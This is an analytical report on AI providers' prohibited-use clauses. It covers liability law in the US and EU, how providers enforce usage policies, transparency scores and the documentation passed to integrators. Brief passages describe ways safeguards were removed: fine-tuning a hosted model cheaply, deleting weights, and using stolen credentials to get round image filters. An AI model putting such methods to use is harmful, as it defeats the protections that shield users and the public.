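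The doctrine gives the AI company a reason to limit its involvement with the app firm. If its engineers help write the dosing instructions, a court may find that they participated in the design. But according to the Restatement's commentary, technical advice about a component doesn't by itself amount to substantial participation. So the company could probably send the firm a list of known failures without losing its protection. A cautious lawyer may still advise against a long exchange about how to fix the failures, because advice can gradually turn into design work.

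Suppliers usually don't have to warn an expert buyer that a component is unsuitable for the buyer's special purpose. The commentary leaves open whether a supplier must warn a buyer who lacks expertise and doesn't understand the risk, when the supplier knows about both the risk and the buyer's ignorance. A two-person start-up with a dosing app could be such a buyer if its AI provider has noticed the app. A provider that hasn't noticed the app has a better chance of avoiding a duty to warn.

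The American case that most closely involves an AI supply chain is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A 14-year-old formed an intense emotional relationship with a chatbot on the Character.AI app and died by suicide. His mother sued the app's maker and Google, which she accused of supplying technology for the app. According to *AI Product Liability* (2026), an analysis by the law firm K&L Gates, a federal court in Florida treated the mass-market app as a product in 2025 and let the claims against Google proceed. The court accepted that Google could be liable as a component supplier if the allegations were true, including the allegation that Google had played a substantial part in integrating its models into the app.

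Google, however, had closer ties to Character.AI than an ordinary supplier would, since the company's founders had developed chatbots at Google before leaving to start it. According to the law firm Anderson Kill, the family also accused Google of aiding and abetting by providing computing infrastructure and investment despite knowing the risks. Google denied that it had designed or managed the app. An AI company that only sells access to its model could more easily deny taking part in an app's design.

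The ruling only allowed the claims to go ahead. In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether Google was a component supplier or whether its models were defective. The case also didn't depend on a customer's breach of a usage policy. Still, the ruling shows that a model supplier can't count on an early dismissal just because another company's name is on the product.

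### Warnings passed on by the integrator

A supplier often cannot directly reach the people its product might harm, so American courts may accept that it did enough by warning the company in between. The best-known example is prescription medicine, where the manufacturer warns the doctor and the doctor advises the patient.

The California Supreme Court set out a version of this defense for industrial suppliers in *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), an asbestos case that the supplier lost. To use the defense, a supplier must either give the buyer an adequate warning or sell to a buyer it knows is, or should be, aware of the danger. It must also actually and reasonably rely on the buyer to warn the people at risk.

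This doctrine gives the AI company a reason to disclose known failures. Suppose it told the app firm that the assistant confuses units in about one dosing answer in fifty, and recommended an independent check of every dose. If the firm ignored the advice, the company could argue that it had met its responsibility, which it couldn't argue about a failure it knew about but didn't disclose.

A ban is a poor substitute for such a warning because it doesn't describe the danger, which leaves the app firm with nothing specific to pass on to patients. The AI company would also struggle to show that it relied on the firm to warn patients while claiming not to know the firm existed. It could argue that any medical software firm should know that chat assistants invent facts. That argument would be stronger against a hospital group with its own AI team than against a start-up, and for a general tendency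 to make mistakes than for a particular error with units.

### What the provider knew

Providers have some reason to fear that knowledge of a forbidden use will count against them. The aiding-and-abetting claim against Google was about what it knew. Knowledge is also central to lawsuits over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. According to the claim reported by Michigan Public (2026), OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" but didn't tell the authorities. Families filed seven suits in April, alleging negligence and the supply of a dangerously defective product. People who were at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, filed thirty more in September (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*).

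OpenAI has made the opposite argument in another case. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, it asked a Florida federal court to dismiss a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it couldn't have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack. A provider might conclude that flagging dangerous users creates liability, while not noticing them provides a defence. But these suits concern individual users who planned violence, and filing a claim doesn't show that it will succeed.

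Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 2013 that Google had to act once it knew that its search engine's automatic suggestions were violating someone's rights. A company and its founder had sued because the search engine paired the founder's name with "Scientology" and "fraud". Hacker and Holweg argue that the same principle should apply to developers of generative AI and to companies that adapt their models. Under that principle, a patient's complaint about the dosing app might oblige the AI company to act, even if it had no duty to look for such apps beforehand.

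The opposing argument is that silence also creates liability. Courts that apply negligence consider both what the company knew and what a reasonable company would have known. Hacker and Holweg would generally relieve a model's developer of liability for risks that arise only from a customer's use of it, unless the developer failed to give adequate instructions or warnings about known limitations. This exception depends on what the developer knew about its model, and it may know about the confused units from its own tests even if it has never heard of the app.

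Knowing about a forbidden use is therefore riskiest for a provider that does nothing about it. A provider that finds the dosing app can send a warning, add a technical safeguard or close the account, and each would help its defence. Monitoring becomes riskier if the provider finds more forbidden products than it can deal with.

Suppose that forbidden medical apps injure 10 patients a year and that each successful claim is worth €400,000. If the provider never looks for the apps, each patient has a 20 per cent chance of winning, so the provider expects to pay €800,000 a year. If it finds the apps and sends effective warnings, injuries fall to four and each patient's chance of winning stays at 20 per cent, so it expects to pay €320,000. If it finds the apps and does nothing, each patient's chance of winning rises to 60 per cent, so it expects to pay €2.4 million.

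With these invented figures, monitoring saves money only if the provider acts on at least 77 per cent of the apps it finds. A provider with a small compliance team might decide that not monitoring is cheaper, although patients would be safer if it monitored and acted on only half of the apps it found. A legal safe harbour for providers that investigate and warn would reduce this problem, as long as it didn't also protect those that investigate and do nothing.

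### The EU's new product liability rules

Under the revised EU Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), an injured person doesn't have to prove fault, so a provider's knowledge matters less. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly covers software, including AI systems and models. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, so claims based on fault still depend on each country's law.

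The new rules also need national laws to take effect, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt them. In a country that misses the deadline, the patient can't normally sue a private company under the Directive alone, though courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as possible. Products already on the market remain under the 1985 directive, and lawyers have long disputed whether it covers software sold on its own. A dosing app launched in 2027 but built on an older version of an assistant could therefore raise disputes over which rules apply to which part.

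Under the new rules, the app firm is the manufacturer of the app, and the AI company may be liable as the manufacturer of a defective component. If both are liable, the patient can recover the whole €400,000 from either. No contract can limit or exclude that liability towards her, and a court can't reduce her compensation because another company also contributed to the injury. The €9,000 cap matters only when the two companies divide the cost under national law.

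The ban may still help the AI company argue that its assistant wasn't defective. Courts will consider what safety a person is entitled to expect, given how the company presents the product and how people can reasonably be expected to use it. The company could say that nobody is entitled to expect safe dosing advice from a general assistant whose terms forbid medical uses. The patient could reply that millions of people ask such assistants about their health, and that she saw only the app's promises.

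Under the Directive's introductory recitals, misuse is foreseeable if it isn't unreasonable in the circumstances, and warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe. Both points support her. A detailed list of failures would therefore protect the AI company less than it might under California's rule on intermediaries. The list could still prevent the injury by helping the app firm catch the error.

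A component manufacturer is also not liable if the defect comes from the finished product's design or from the instructions of that product's manufacturer. Hacker and Holweg suggest finding the source of a failure by testing the model with and without the integrator's changes. If the original assistant gets 30 of 1,000 dosing questions wrong and the app gets 31 wrong, the fault would seem to lie mainly in the assistant. If the assistant gets none wrong and the app gets 31 wrong, the fault lies with the app firm. If both add substantially to the errors, both companies may be liable.

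Such a test is possible only if the AI company has kept the version of the model that the app used. Even if the test traces an error to the assistant, it may not show that the assistant was *defective*. A court would still have to decide whether 30 wrong doses in 1,000 are a defect in a product whose manufacturer had forbidden its use for dosing.

Hacker and Holweg want the Directive and the AI Act to assign responsibility in the same way, so that a company that becomes the new provider of a modified AI system or model also counts as its new manufacturer. The app firm would then be liable for its changes but could avoid liability for a defect in a part it hadn't changed. The AI company could still be liable for that part, even if its terms had released it from sharing information under Article 25(2).

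The exclusion in Article 25(2) could protect the AI company in another way. Germany and some other countries let people claim damages when a company breaks a law that protects individuals, and Hacker and Holweg consider the AI Act such a law. If the AI company had to warn the app firm about known failures and didn't, the patient could try to base a claim on that breach. A clear exclusion of high-risk uses removes that duty, and with it the basis for this claim. The patient could still argue that the company violated its general duty of care, but she would have to establish what that duty required.

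### Claims by rejected applicants

The Directive gives no claim to an applicant whom the hiring tool wrongly rejected. It covers death, personal injury, damage to consumers' property, and lost or corrupted consumer data. Hacker and Holweg list discrimination among the harms it excludes, so the applicant would have to rely on discrimination law or national tort law.

The best-known American lawsuit over a hiring tool is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's screening software discriminated against him when he applied for more than 100 jobs. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed him to argue that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because the employers had allegedly let its software do part of the screening. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for the age discrimination claims to proceed as a collective action. The case was still going on when *Barriers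 to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) used it as an example.

Workday's position is closer to the hiring firm's than to the AI company's. If the ruling stands, an integrator can't avoid an applicant's claim just because the employer made the final decision. It is less clear that the same reasoning would apply to the AI company. An employer that has never dealt with that company hasn't clearly delegated anything to it, and a ban on hiring uses would help the company show that it never agreed to act for employers. A prohibited-use clause may therefore protect a provider better in an American discrimination case than in a case about physical injury.

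Hacker and Holweg read European law much more strictly. They argue that liability for discrimination doesn't depend on fault, and that everyone who contributes significantly to causing the harm is jointly liable for all of it. On that view, a provider whose model marked down older applicants could be liable to them despite having banned that use. But EU employment discrimination rules are aimed mainly at employers, so a court would have to extend them to a supplier two steps away.

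### Whether the claimant can prove it

An applicant who sues her employer may never see the evidence she needs. Cen and colleagues examined disputes over access to evidence about AI and other automated systems, and found that many ended before trial because claimants couldn't get enough evidence to support their claims. To obtain evidence, a claimant often has to show why she needs it, which may be impossible without seeing some of it first.

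The problem is worse if the employer or its supplier bought the AI from another company. That company is then not a party to the lawsuit, and courts are more reluctant to make non-parties hand over evidence. The provider may also have since updated or withdrawn the model that ranked the applicant.

Companies can resist a request by arguing that the software played only a minor part and that people made the final decision. Cen and colleagues found this argument in *Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, a case about an insurer's use of an algorithm in decisions on care. A usage policy that requires human review may make the argument easier. Everyone in the supply chain can then point to the recruiter who was supposed to check the ranking, although the policy doesn't show that the recruiter did.

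Courts may also accept a general description of a system in place of the system itself. Cen and colleagues looked at all 24 proceedings over access to the source code of TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA evidence. The courts declined to order disclosure in 21 of them. Another court ordered disclosure of a similar program, and an audit then found a design choice that overstated the likelihood of guilt and wasn't revealed in the documentation. Most of these disputes were in criminal cases, so the proportion may not carry over to a claim about hiring. But the audit shows why a model card alone may not be enough to prove that a model is biased.

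Cen and colleagues point out that claimants can sometimes use one kind of access instead of another. An applicant's expert might not need the model's internal workings if the court ordered enough access to run thousands of paired applications, along with the logs and computing power. The hiring firm needed much the same access to test the tool before selling it.

A provider that tells integrators nothing also leaves less evidence in their files. If the AI company had sent the hiring firm a list of known biases, an applicant suing the firm could request that list through ordinary discovery. If it sent nothing, she has to get the information from the AI company, which may not be a party to the case. So saying nothing can protect the provider in practice, even under a rule that rewards warnings.

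The new Directive makes this strategy less effective for physical injuries in the EU. Once the patient has made a plausible case, a court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the defendant refuses, the court must presume that its product was defective, and the defendant has to prove otherwise. But the patient can use these rules against the AI company only if she sues it as well as the app firm, and the app may not show whose model it runs on.

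## Whether prohibitions stop the prohibited use

Liability law mostly applies after someone has been harmed. A prohibited-use clause is meant to work earlier, either by leading the hiring firm to drop its tool or by letting the AI company cut the firm off before the tool ranks anyone. If these clauses worked reliably, few firms would be in breach, so what providers withhold from those firms would matter much less.

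### The case for restricting use

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) lists limits on where customers may use a product among the ways AI providers can manage risk. A provider can hold its customers to a defined scope so that they don't use a model in unsafe settings it wasn't built or tested for. The catalogue marks some measures as experimental, but not this one. It doesn't assess when measures should be used, so the entry shows that the practice is recognised but not whether it works.

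Prohibited-use clauses probably work best on large customers. A hospital group, for example, has lawyers who read supplier contracts, and it could lose access to the model its product depends on if it breaches one. Klyman expects businesses to comply with usage policies because of the legal risk, even when the developer can't see what they are doing. He also says most customers don't want to do anything forbidden, so a clear rule can guide them without enforcement. He bases this on incentives and doesn't measure compliance.

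A prohibited-use clause also lets the provider act quickly. If the provider finds a customer using a prohibited hiring tool, it can suspend the account for breach of contract without first proving that the tool is biased. Without the clause, it might have to find another reason to suspend the account or wait for a complaint.

Some restrictions affect customers who have never read them, because developers train their models to match their policies. Klyman gives the example of Llama 2, which Meta trained to avoid categories of content that closely match its usage policy, including unqualified medical and financial advice. A company making a dosing app would have a problem if the model refused to suggest a dose.

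There is also a practical argument for placing controls on the provider. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, point out that the firms that adapt models are numerous, varied and spread across the world, which makes them hard to regulate directly. They expect governments will need to require model developers to guard against risky modifications, for example by limiting which changes customers can make. But they warn that such rules could make developers too restrictive, and that downstream firms may lack the information or access to manage the risks that remain.

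### What providers disclose about enforcement

Klyman reports that only three of ten leading developers disclosed how they enforced their usage policies, and only two gave users any justification when they enforced them. The figures come from the first Foundation Model Transparency Index, for which Stanford researchers scored developers in 2023 on what they make public.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, covers 13 companies and has five indicators for usage policies. They measure whether each company discloses who may use its model, which uses it allows or forbids, how it enforces the policy, its enforcement statistics, and whether the rules vary by region. All 13 companies disclosed the first two, so their total scores on these five indicators show roughly how much each disclosed about enforcement.

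| Companies | Indicators met, out of five | Disclosure of enforcement methods and statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5 | Both |
| AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Writer | 4 | At least one |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI | 3 | At most one |
| Meta | 2 | Neither |

So at most six of the 13 companies disclosed both how they enforced their policies and how often. This isn't directly comparable with the 2023 result, because the index has since replaced its questions about justifications and appeals with the ones about statistics and regions. The index also measures only what companies disclose, which may not reflect how strictly they enforce their policies.

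Some providers don't know enough about how their models are used to enforce their terms. According to Wan and colleagues, IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, disclosed that they lack key information about customers' use. Cloud companies that resell models might be better placed to check, but Klyman found little evidence that they enforce developers' policies. A cloud company with seven suppliers would need either a separate enforcement system for each policy or to apply the strictest rule on every subject to all the models it sells.

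Few laws make providers enforce their own policies. Klyman notes that neither the EU's AI Act nor companies' voluntary commitments to the White House require it. China's 2023 rules on generative AI do require providers to respond, at least to illegal activities, with measures such as warnings, limits on functions or suspension.

### Malicious users and commercial integrators

Providers' reports on misuse are mainly about people with bad intentions. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that since February 2024 it had disrupted more than 40 networks that broke its usage policies. The report's cases included covert influence operations, scams and malicious hacking. Anthropic's August 2025 threat report described a criminal who had used Claude in an extortion campaign against at least 17 organisations.

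Such figures show that providers do close accounts, but they are weak evidence about the hiring firm, because they count malicious networks rather than registered companies whose otherwise lawful products breach the terms. A ban on fraud also involves a different trade-off from a ban on hiring tools. Nobody wants a provider to send fraudsters a list of the model's weaknesses, so the public loses nothing when the provider withholds it.

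Commercial breaches may also be harder to spot. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, observe that a fraudulent email can look identical to an innocent one. Similarly, a request to summarise a job application could come from a prohibited ranking tool or from a manager preparing for an interview. Thousands of requests with the same instructions would look more suspicious, but the provider would have to examine its customers' confidential data to notice the pattern.

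OpenAI has acted against commercial integrators in a few publicised cases. In January 2024 it banned the developer of a chatbot that imitated the US presidential candidate Dean Phillips, which was built for a political committee that supported him. It later suspended the maker of an AI toy. Both products attracted public attention, which a hiring tool sold to employers may never do. Two cases are too few to establish how often providers find prohibited products, or how they respond to those that attract less attention.

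Models often don't enforce the terms either. Henderson and Lemley found that models would answer requests for medical, financial and legal advice despite terms that restricted such advice. This weakens the argument that training a model to follow a policy extends the policy to customers who haven't read it. But a provider can't block every medical question, because the policy may allow use by a doctor who reviews each answer, and the model usually can't detect whether a doctor is doing so.

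### Whether a court would enforce the terms

A provider could also sue a customer for breaking its terms. Henderson and Lemley doubt that this threat is as strong as it looks, at least under American law.

A software licence normally depends on copyright. The owner could forbid all copying, so it can permit copying on conditions and sue for infringement if a user breaks them. Henderson and Lemley argue that AI developers probably own no copyright in a model's outputs or its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. The outputs usually have no human author, and most developers disclaim ownership of them. An automated process produces the weights, and courts may treat them as a functional procedure rather than a creative work.

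The developer would then have to rely on contract law, which also has gaps. Some American courts won't enforce a contract that forbids copying material that copyright law allows people to copy. A contract also binds only the people who agreed to it, so a company that gets a model or its outputs from someone else may have no obligation to the developer. Henderson and Lemley don't expect laws against hacking or bypassing technical locks to help much.

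These objections are weaker for a model that customers reach over the internet. The hiring firm agreed to the provider's terms, and a ban on ranking applicants restricts what the firm does with a service, not what it copies. The provider can close the account without going to court. But it might have little to gain from suing, because the firm has paid its bills and, until an applicant brings a claim, the provider would struggle to show that the breach had cost it anything.

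As of late 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce its responsible-use terms. They found this telling because there were good test cases. The terms of popular image generators would prohibit sexual images of real people made without their consent, and many people were making them. San Francisco's City Attorney, rather than a developer, sued the operators of websites that made such images. Legal costs hardly explain why developers didn't sue, since some developers are among the world's largest companies.

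In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group it accused of using stolen customer credentials to enter its Azure OpenAI service and get round the safeguards on image generation. Its claims included violations of hacking and racketeering laws. The suit did not seek to enforce a use restriction against an ordinary customer, so it is weak evidence of whether a provider would sue the hiring firm for building a forbidden product through its own paid account.

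Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislators decide which uses of AI to restrict than leave this to companies' terms. California's AI Transparency Act combines the two approaches. A developer covered by the Act must require its licensees to preserve a system's ability to label AI-generated content. If the developer learns that a licensee has removed that ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. Article 25(2) of the EU's AI Act, by contrast, lets a provider rely on its exclusion without acting on breaches.

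### Models that anyone can download

A provider that publishes its model's weights can't stop a prohibited use by closing the user's account. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model on their own computers, where the provider doesn't see their requests. The provider can't recall the copies if it discovers a prohibited use. Gipiškis and colleagues note that developers can vet people before a download and make them sign terms, but that these terms often do little in practice to prevent unauthorised use or distribution.

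Users can also remove the safeguards that the developer trained into the model. Henderson and Lemley cite research in which deleting 3 per cent of a model's weights was enough to do this. Other researchers removed the safeguards from a version of ChatGPT, a hosted model, by spending less than a dollar on OpenAI's customisation service. But OpenAI can monitor that service, change it or ban the customer, while the developer of a downloaded model can do none of these.

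Meta's experience with its Llama models shows how little a developer can do once copies are circulating. Meta sent takedown requests to websites that hosted unofficial copies of the first Llama, but gave up as the copies multiplied and some recipients contested the requests. It nevertheless told a US government agency in 2024 that it released models responsibly, citing the Llama 2 usage policy's ban on specific high-risk uses.

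That policy forbade military uses. In November 2024 Reuters reported, in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama*, that researchers with links to China's armed forces had still adapted an early Llama model. Their paper described ChatBIT, a chatbot for gathering intelligence and answering questions, which they had built by training the model further on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. Meta replied that any use of its models by the People's Liberation Army was unauthorised and broke its policy. It also called a single, outdated Llama model irrelevant given the scale of China's own investment in AI.

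Within days, Meta announced that US government agencies and their contractors could use Llama for national security work. American defence companies had presumably been reluctant to build on the model without permission, because otherwise the announcement would have had little point. If so, the ban restrained companies that Meta could sue or that cared about their legal position, but not researchers beyond Meta's reach. Similarly, careful hiring firms might obey the terms of a downloadable model while careless ones ignored them, and the developer could not tell how many firms did each.

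### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 a provider's restrictions did hinder a very large customer. Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers it considers a danger to national security.

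The courts then reached conflicting conclusions. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

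The Pentagon refused the terms, though it could have accepted them and quietly ignored them. Its refusal suggests that it expected the restrictions to matter, either because of the contract itself or because Anthropic might change or withdraw the model. The refusal is better evidence that a large customer takes a restriction seriously than a count of banned accounts is.

The episode is weaker evidence that the restriction prevented the uses Anthropic objected to, because the Pentagon could turn to other suppliers. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department at the end of February 2026, and said that it also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. Anthropic's terms may have affected what the rest of the industry was willing to offer.

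The dispute was also more favourable to restrictions than the hiring case, because the two sides negotiated and Anthropic therefore knew who the customer was and which uses were in dispute. A start-up that clicks "accept" on standard terms doesn't reveal its plans. Insisting on its restrictions had serious consequences for Anthropic, which might lead another provider to keep a strict public policy while granting its largest customers private exceptions.

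### Why the deterred share is hard to measure

To find out how many firms a ban deters, a researcher would have to know how many would have built the product without it. Projects dropped because of a ban leave almost no trace. A company lawyer may read the policy and reject the idea in a short meeting, or a founder may assume the use is forbidden and never write a plan.

Firms that go ahead with a prohibited use are also hard to count, because they have a reason to hide which model they use. Providers publish little that would help identify them. On average, the companies in the 2025 index met only 25 per cent of the indicators on usage data and 29 per cent of those on impact, which cover, among other things, the main outside products built on a model. Wan and colleagues found that no company gave detailed statistics on how much people used its flagship model.

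Suppose an investigator finds 60 hiring tools built on a model whose terms forbid them. The ban deterred a third of firms if 90 would otherwise have built such tools, and 90 per cent if 600 would have. At the accident rates used earlier, the ban would do more harm than good in the first case and clearly succeed in the second, but the investigator would find the same 60 tools in both. If the search had missed half the tools, the true total would be 120. Deterrence would then be zero in the first case, because 120 exceeds the 90 expected without a ban, and 80 per cent in the second.

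Counts of closed accounts don't show whether a prohibition stops the prohibited use. A provider that doubles its bans may have improved its detection or may face twice as many violations. Every ban also involves a customer whom the clause failed to deter.

Some firms that obey a ban switch to another model. Klyman suggests that cautious legal teams may recommend models without use restrictions. Several developers have released such models, and the licences for Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B and xAI's Grok-1, for example, do not ban hiring tools. The first provider would regard the firm as deterred, but the firm would still use a tool to rank applicants, perhaps one built on a weaker model.

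Studies of licences give only indirect evidence of whether prohibitions work. Klyman cites a finding that more than 3,000 models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, carry Meta's Llama 2 licence with its use restrictions. This shows that developers copy the terms widely, but not how many users obey them. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt et al., 2025) reports that 35.5 per cent of the transitions from models to open-source applications dropped restrictive licence clauses by relicensing under more permissive terms. That suggests many integrators don't read licences closely or don't care what they require. It doesn't show that they put the models to forbidden uses, and companies that sell to hospitals or banks may be more careful than volunteers who share code.

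A survey could ask software companies whether a provider's terms had led them to abandon a product or switch to another model. Firms might answer candidly about abandoned products but would be less likely to admit to a current breach. A researcher could also compare the number of military products built on OpenAI's models before and after January 2024, when the company removed its ban on "military and warfare" uses. But models also improved and military demand grew over the same period, so part of any increase would have happened without the policy change.

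### Screening customers before they build

A provider could instead ask customers who they are and what they plan to build before giving them access. Gipiškis and colleagues mention know-your-customer policies, which banks use to check clients' identities, as one safeguard against the misuse of AI to make biological weapons. They also describe gradual release, in which a provider starts with a small, selected group of customers and can update or withdraw the system if problems appear.

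Providers can check who a customer is more easily than what the customer intends to do. In April 2025 OpenAI introduced verification by government-issued ID for organisations seeking access to some advanced models. This may discourage criminals and help the company keep out people it has already banned. The hiring firm would pass, because its founders have valid passports and no reason to hide who they are. To learn what the firm's product does, the provider would have to ask, as OpenAI did until it stopped registering applications in 2022.

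Screening customers by purpose would let a provider refuse unsuitable products and give safety information to the makers of the others. Suppose 200 firms want to build hiring tools, and the yearly accident rate is again 1 per cent for products whose makers have safety information and 3 per cent for the rest. A ban that comes with no safety information and deters half the firms leads to three accidents a year. If the provider instead screens all 200 firms, approves 120 and gives them safety information, and 20 of the 80 refused firms build anyway, there will be 1.8 accidents a year. Screening leads to more accidents than the ban only if more than 60 of the 80 refused firms go ahead.

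However, firms can lie on the form, and a firm that buys access through a cloud company may never see it. Reviews cost money and cause delays, which burden a start-up more than a multinational. The provider may also prefer not to know what its customers build, for fear of liability. In the EU, a provider that approved a hiring tool would undermine any claim that it had clearly excluded high-risk uses.

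Screening would leave a record of firms that asked and were turned away, which a clause that customers accept with a click does not. A year later, the provider could check how many of those firms had launched the product anyway, and whose model they had used.

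## What integrators are told and what they may test

The harm a silent ban adds depends on how much providers tell the customers they permit. Most of the safety information AI companies release is public, but it mostly describes a model in general. The hiring firm needs to know how the model fails when it ranks applicants.

### Documentation scores in the Transparency Index

The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index measures documentation as well as the enforcement of usage policies. Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators for their main models. Seven companies reported on themselves, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public documents, partly with an AI agent. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on 89.4 per cent. The companies could then correct or add information, which raised their totals by almost 10 points on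 average.

The average score was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. The fall is hard to interpret because 55 of the indicators were new and several others were stricter. Stanford CRFM, which runs the index, reports in its summary *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) that 30 per cent of the companies it contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74 per cent a year earlier.

The table gives the percentage of indicators met in the areas closest to safety information.

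| Area | Average of 13 companies | Anthropic | Google | IBM | Meta | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation and safeguards for downstream use | 75 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| Usage policy | 69 | 100 | 80 | 80 | 40 | 60 |
| Monitoring after release | 43 | 57 | 43 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| Safeguards trained into the model | 37 | 80 | 40 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Risks | 32 | 60 | 20 | 100 | 20 | 60 |

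The high scores for downstream use are less reassuring than they look because only one of the five indicators in that area covers whether a company gives integrators documentation for responsible use. The others mainly concern defences against attacks and ways to detect AI-generated content. Seven companies met every indicator in the area, so at least seven provide such documentation. DeepSeek met none of the indicators. The documentation indicator covers responsible use in general, so a company can meet it without describing any failures in hiring.

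Integrators can learn what a provider forbids much more easily than how its model fails. All 13 companies disclosed their usage rules, and 12 published capability tests, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested their models' risks before release and published the results at the time. Wan and colleagues suggest that good capability results help sell a model, whereas reporting risks could expose a company to lawsuits. They don't test this explanation, but it fits the common legal advice against putting dangers in writing.

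A provider can get a full score for risks and still give the hiring firm little information it can use. IBM, which had the highest total in the index's history, reported a score of 0.85 for "discrimination" on a general test of harmful behaviour, where a higher score is better. The hiring firm can't tell from this number whether the model marks down applicants with career breaks.

Every company published a log of changes to its model, but Amazon, DeepSeek, Meta, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI didn't disclose how they number and retire versions, which makes it hard for an integrator to plan repeat tests of its own.

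The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses. Wan and colleagues think business customers may demand more information because they take on some of the model's risks. If so, a prohibited-use clause weakens that demand somewhat, even where the law requires no disclosure, because a firm in breach can't openly ask for information. But Amazon, whose models are also mainly for businesses, scored only 39.

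### Following an integrator's links to the documents

DataRobot, an American company, sells software for building AI applications on other companies' models. The 15 September version of its *AI Policy* (2026) is 42 pages long and lists the terms and documents that come with each model. Under the heading "GPAI Downstream Information", it links to technical documentation, a copyright policy, a summary of the training data, and safety and security documentation. These categories largely follow the EU's documentation rules, so the list is a good example of what a customer at the end of a long supply chain receives.

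What the customer finds depends on both the model and the cloud service that supplies it.

| Model and supplier | Safety documentation that DataRobot lists |
|---|---|
| Claude, directly from Anthropic | Anthropic's model report and pages on its safety policies |
| Claude, through Amazon | An evaluation of Amazon's own Nova Premier model, and an OECD transparency report |
| Claude, through Microsoft | A page about OpenAI's GPT-5.4 |
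| Llama 4, through Amazon | Meta's systemic risk reports |
| Llama 4, through Google | Meta's use policy |
| Qwen 3, through Groq | Alibaba's usage policy |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill, through Groq or Cerebras | None |

A hiring firm that used Claude through Microsoft and followed the safety link in DataRobot's entry would read about another company's model. Anthropic does publish the right documents, and a careful reader could find them because the same entry links to Anthropic's Transparency Hub among the contract terms. DataRobot's error shows how easily such mistakes happen when one company has to keep track of dozens of models from several clouds.

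The entries for Llama 4 and Qwen 3 are more troubling because a customer who looks there for the model's dangers finds a list of prohibited uses. DataRobot may have overlooked better documents, as its own entry for Llama 4 through Amazon suggests. But if an experienced software company files a usage policy under safety documentation, a two-person start-up could easily make the same mistake.

DataRobot also prohibits customers of its hosted version from using it for any of the high-risk purposes listed in the EU's AI Act, so the hiring firm would breach DataRobot's terms even if the AI company allowed the tool. The policy has no such ban for the version that customers run on their own computers. DataRobot describes itself as a component supplier under the Act, so it has the same legal reason to exclude high-risk uses as the AI companies above it in the supply chain.

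### Developers who leave the checking to their users

Interviews with people who write documentation help explain why so much of it is general. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 developers in the United States and Europe who had documented models on open platforms such as Hugging Face for *Navigating Uncertainties*. Most had adapted someone else's model, so many were integrators as well as suppliers. Nine also let the researchers study their documents.

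One developer at a company that makes efficient models advised users in the documentation to check the model's quality again in their final use, which is sensible because a developer can't test every product that strangers might build. The same developer tested much more extensively for paying customers with a known purpose, to prove that the model worked in the cases they cared about. The amount of testing therefore depended on whether the developer knew the use and had a customer to satisfy, and a supplier has neither reason to test a forbidden product that a firm hides from it.

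Other developers wrote mainly to avoid blame. One team pasted the same disclaimer into every model card so that people would know it wasn't liable. Another developer doubted that documentation could prevent misuse and preferred a licence that disclaimed all responsibility. Some worried that describing appropriate uses might make them accountable for inappropriate ones.

Marketing and convenience mattered too. One developer who had left detailed limitations out of his documentation asked, "Why would anyone want to share their weaknesses?" Another tested his model for bias with a well-known benchmark because it was easy to run, but didn't report how often the model invented things because he rarely saw companies measure that. A developer who had documented ethical issues at length said he never received feedback on that part, which gave him little reason to do it again.

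Some of the documents were much better. One model card ruled out assessing people for employment, education or credit because the model wasn't reliable enough for decisions with serious consequences. Another team, with help from its organisation's ethics specialists, asked its model to write CVs for people in photographs and compared the results by race and gender. The team also warned that the model would offer a medical diagnosis if asked. So a developer can discourage a use and describe the relevant failures in the same document, if it has the staff to find them.

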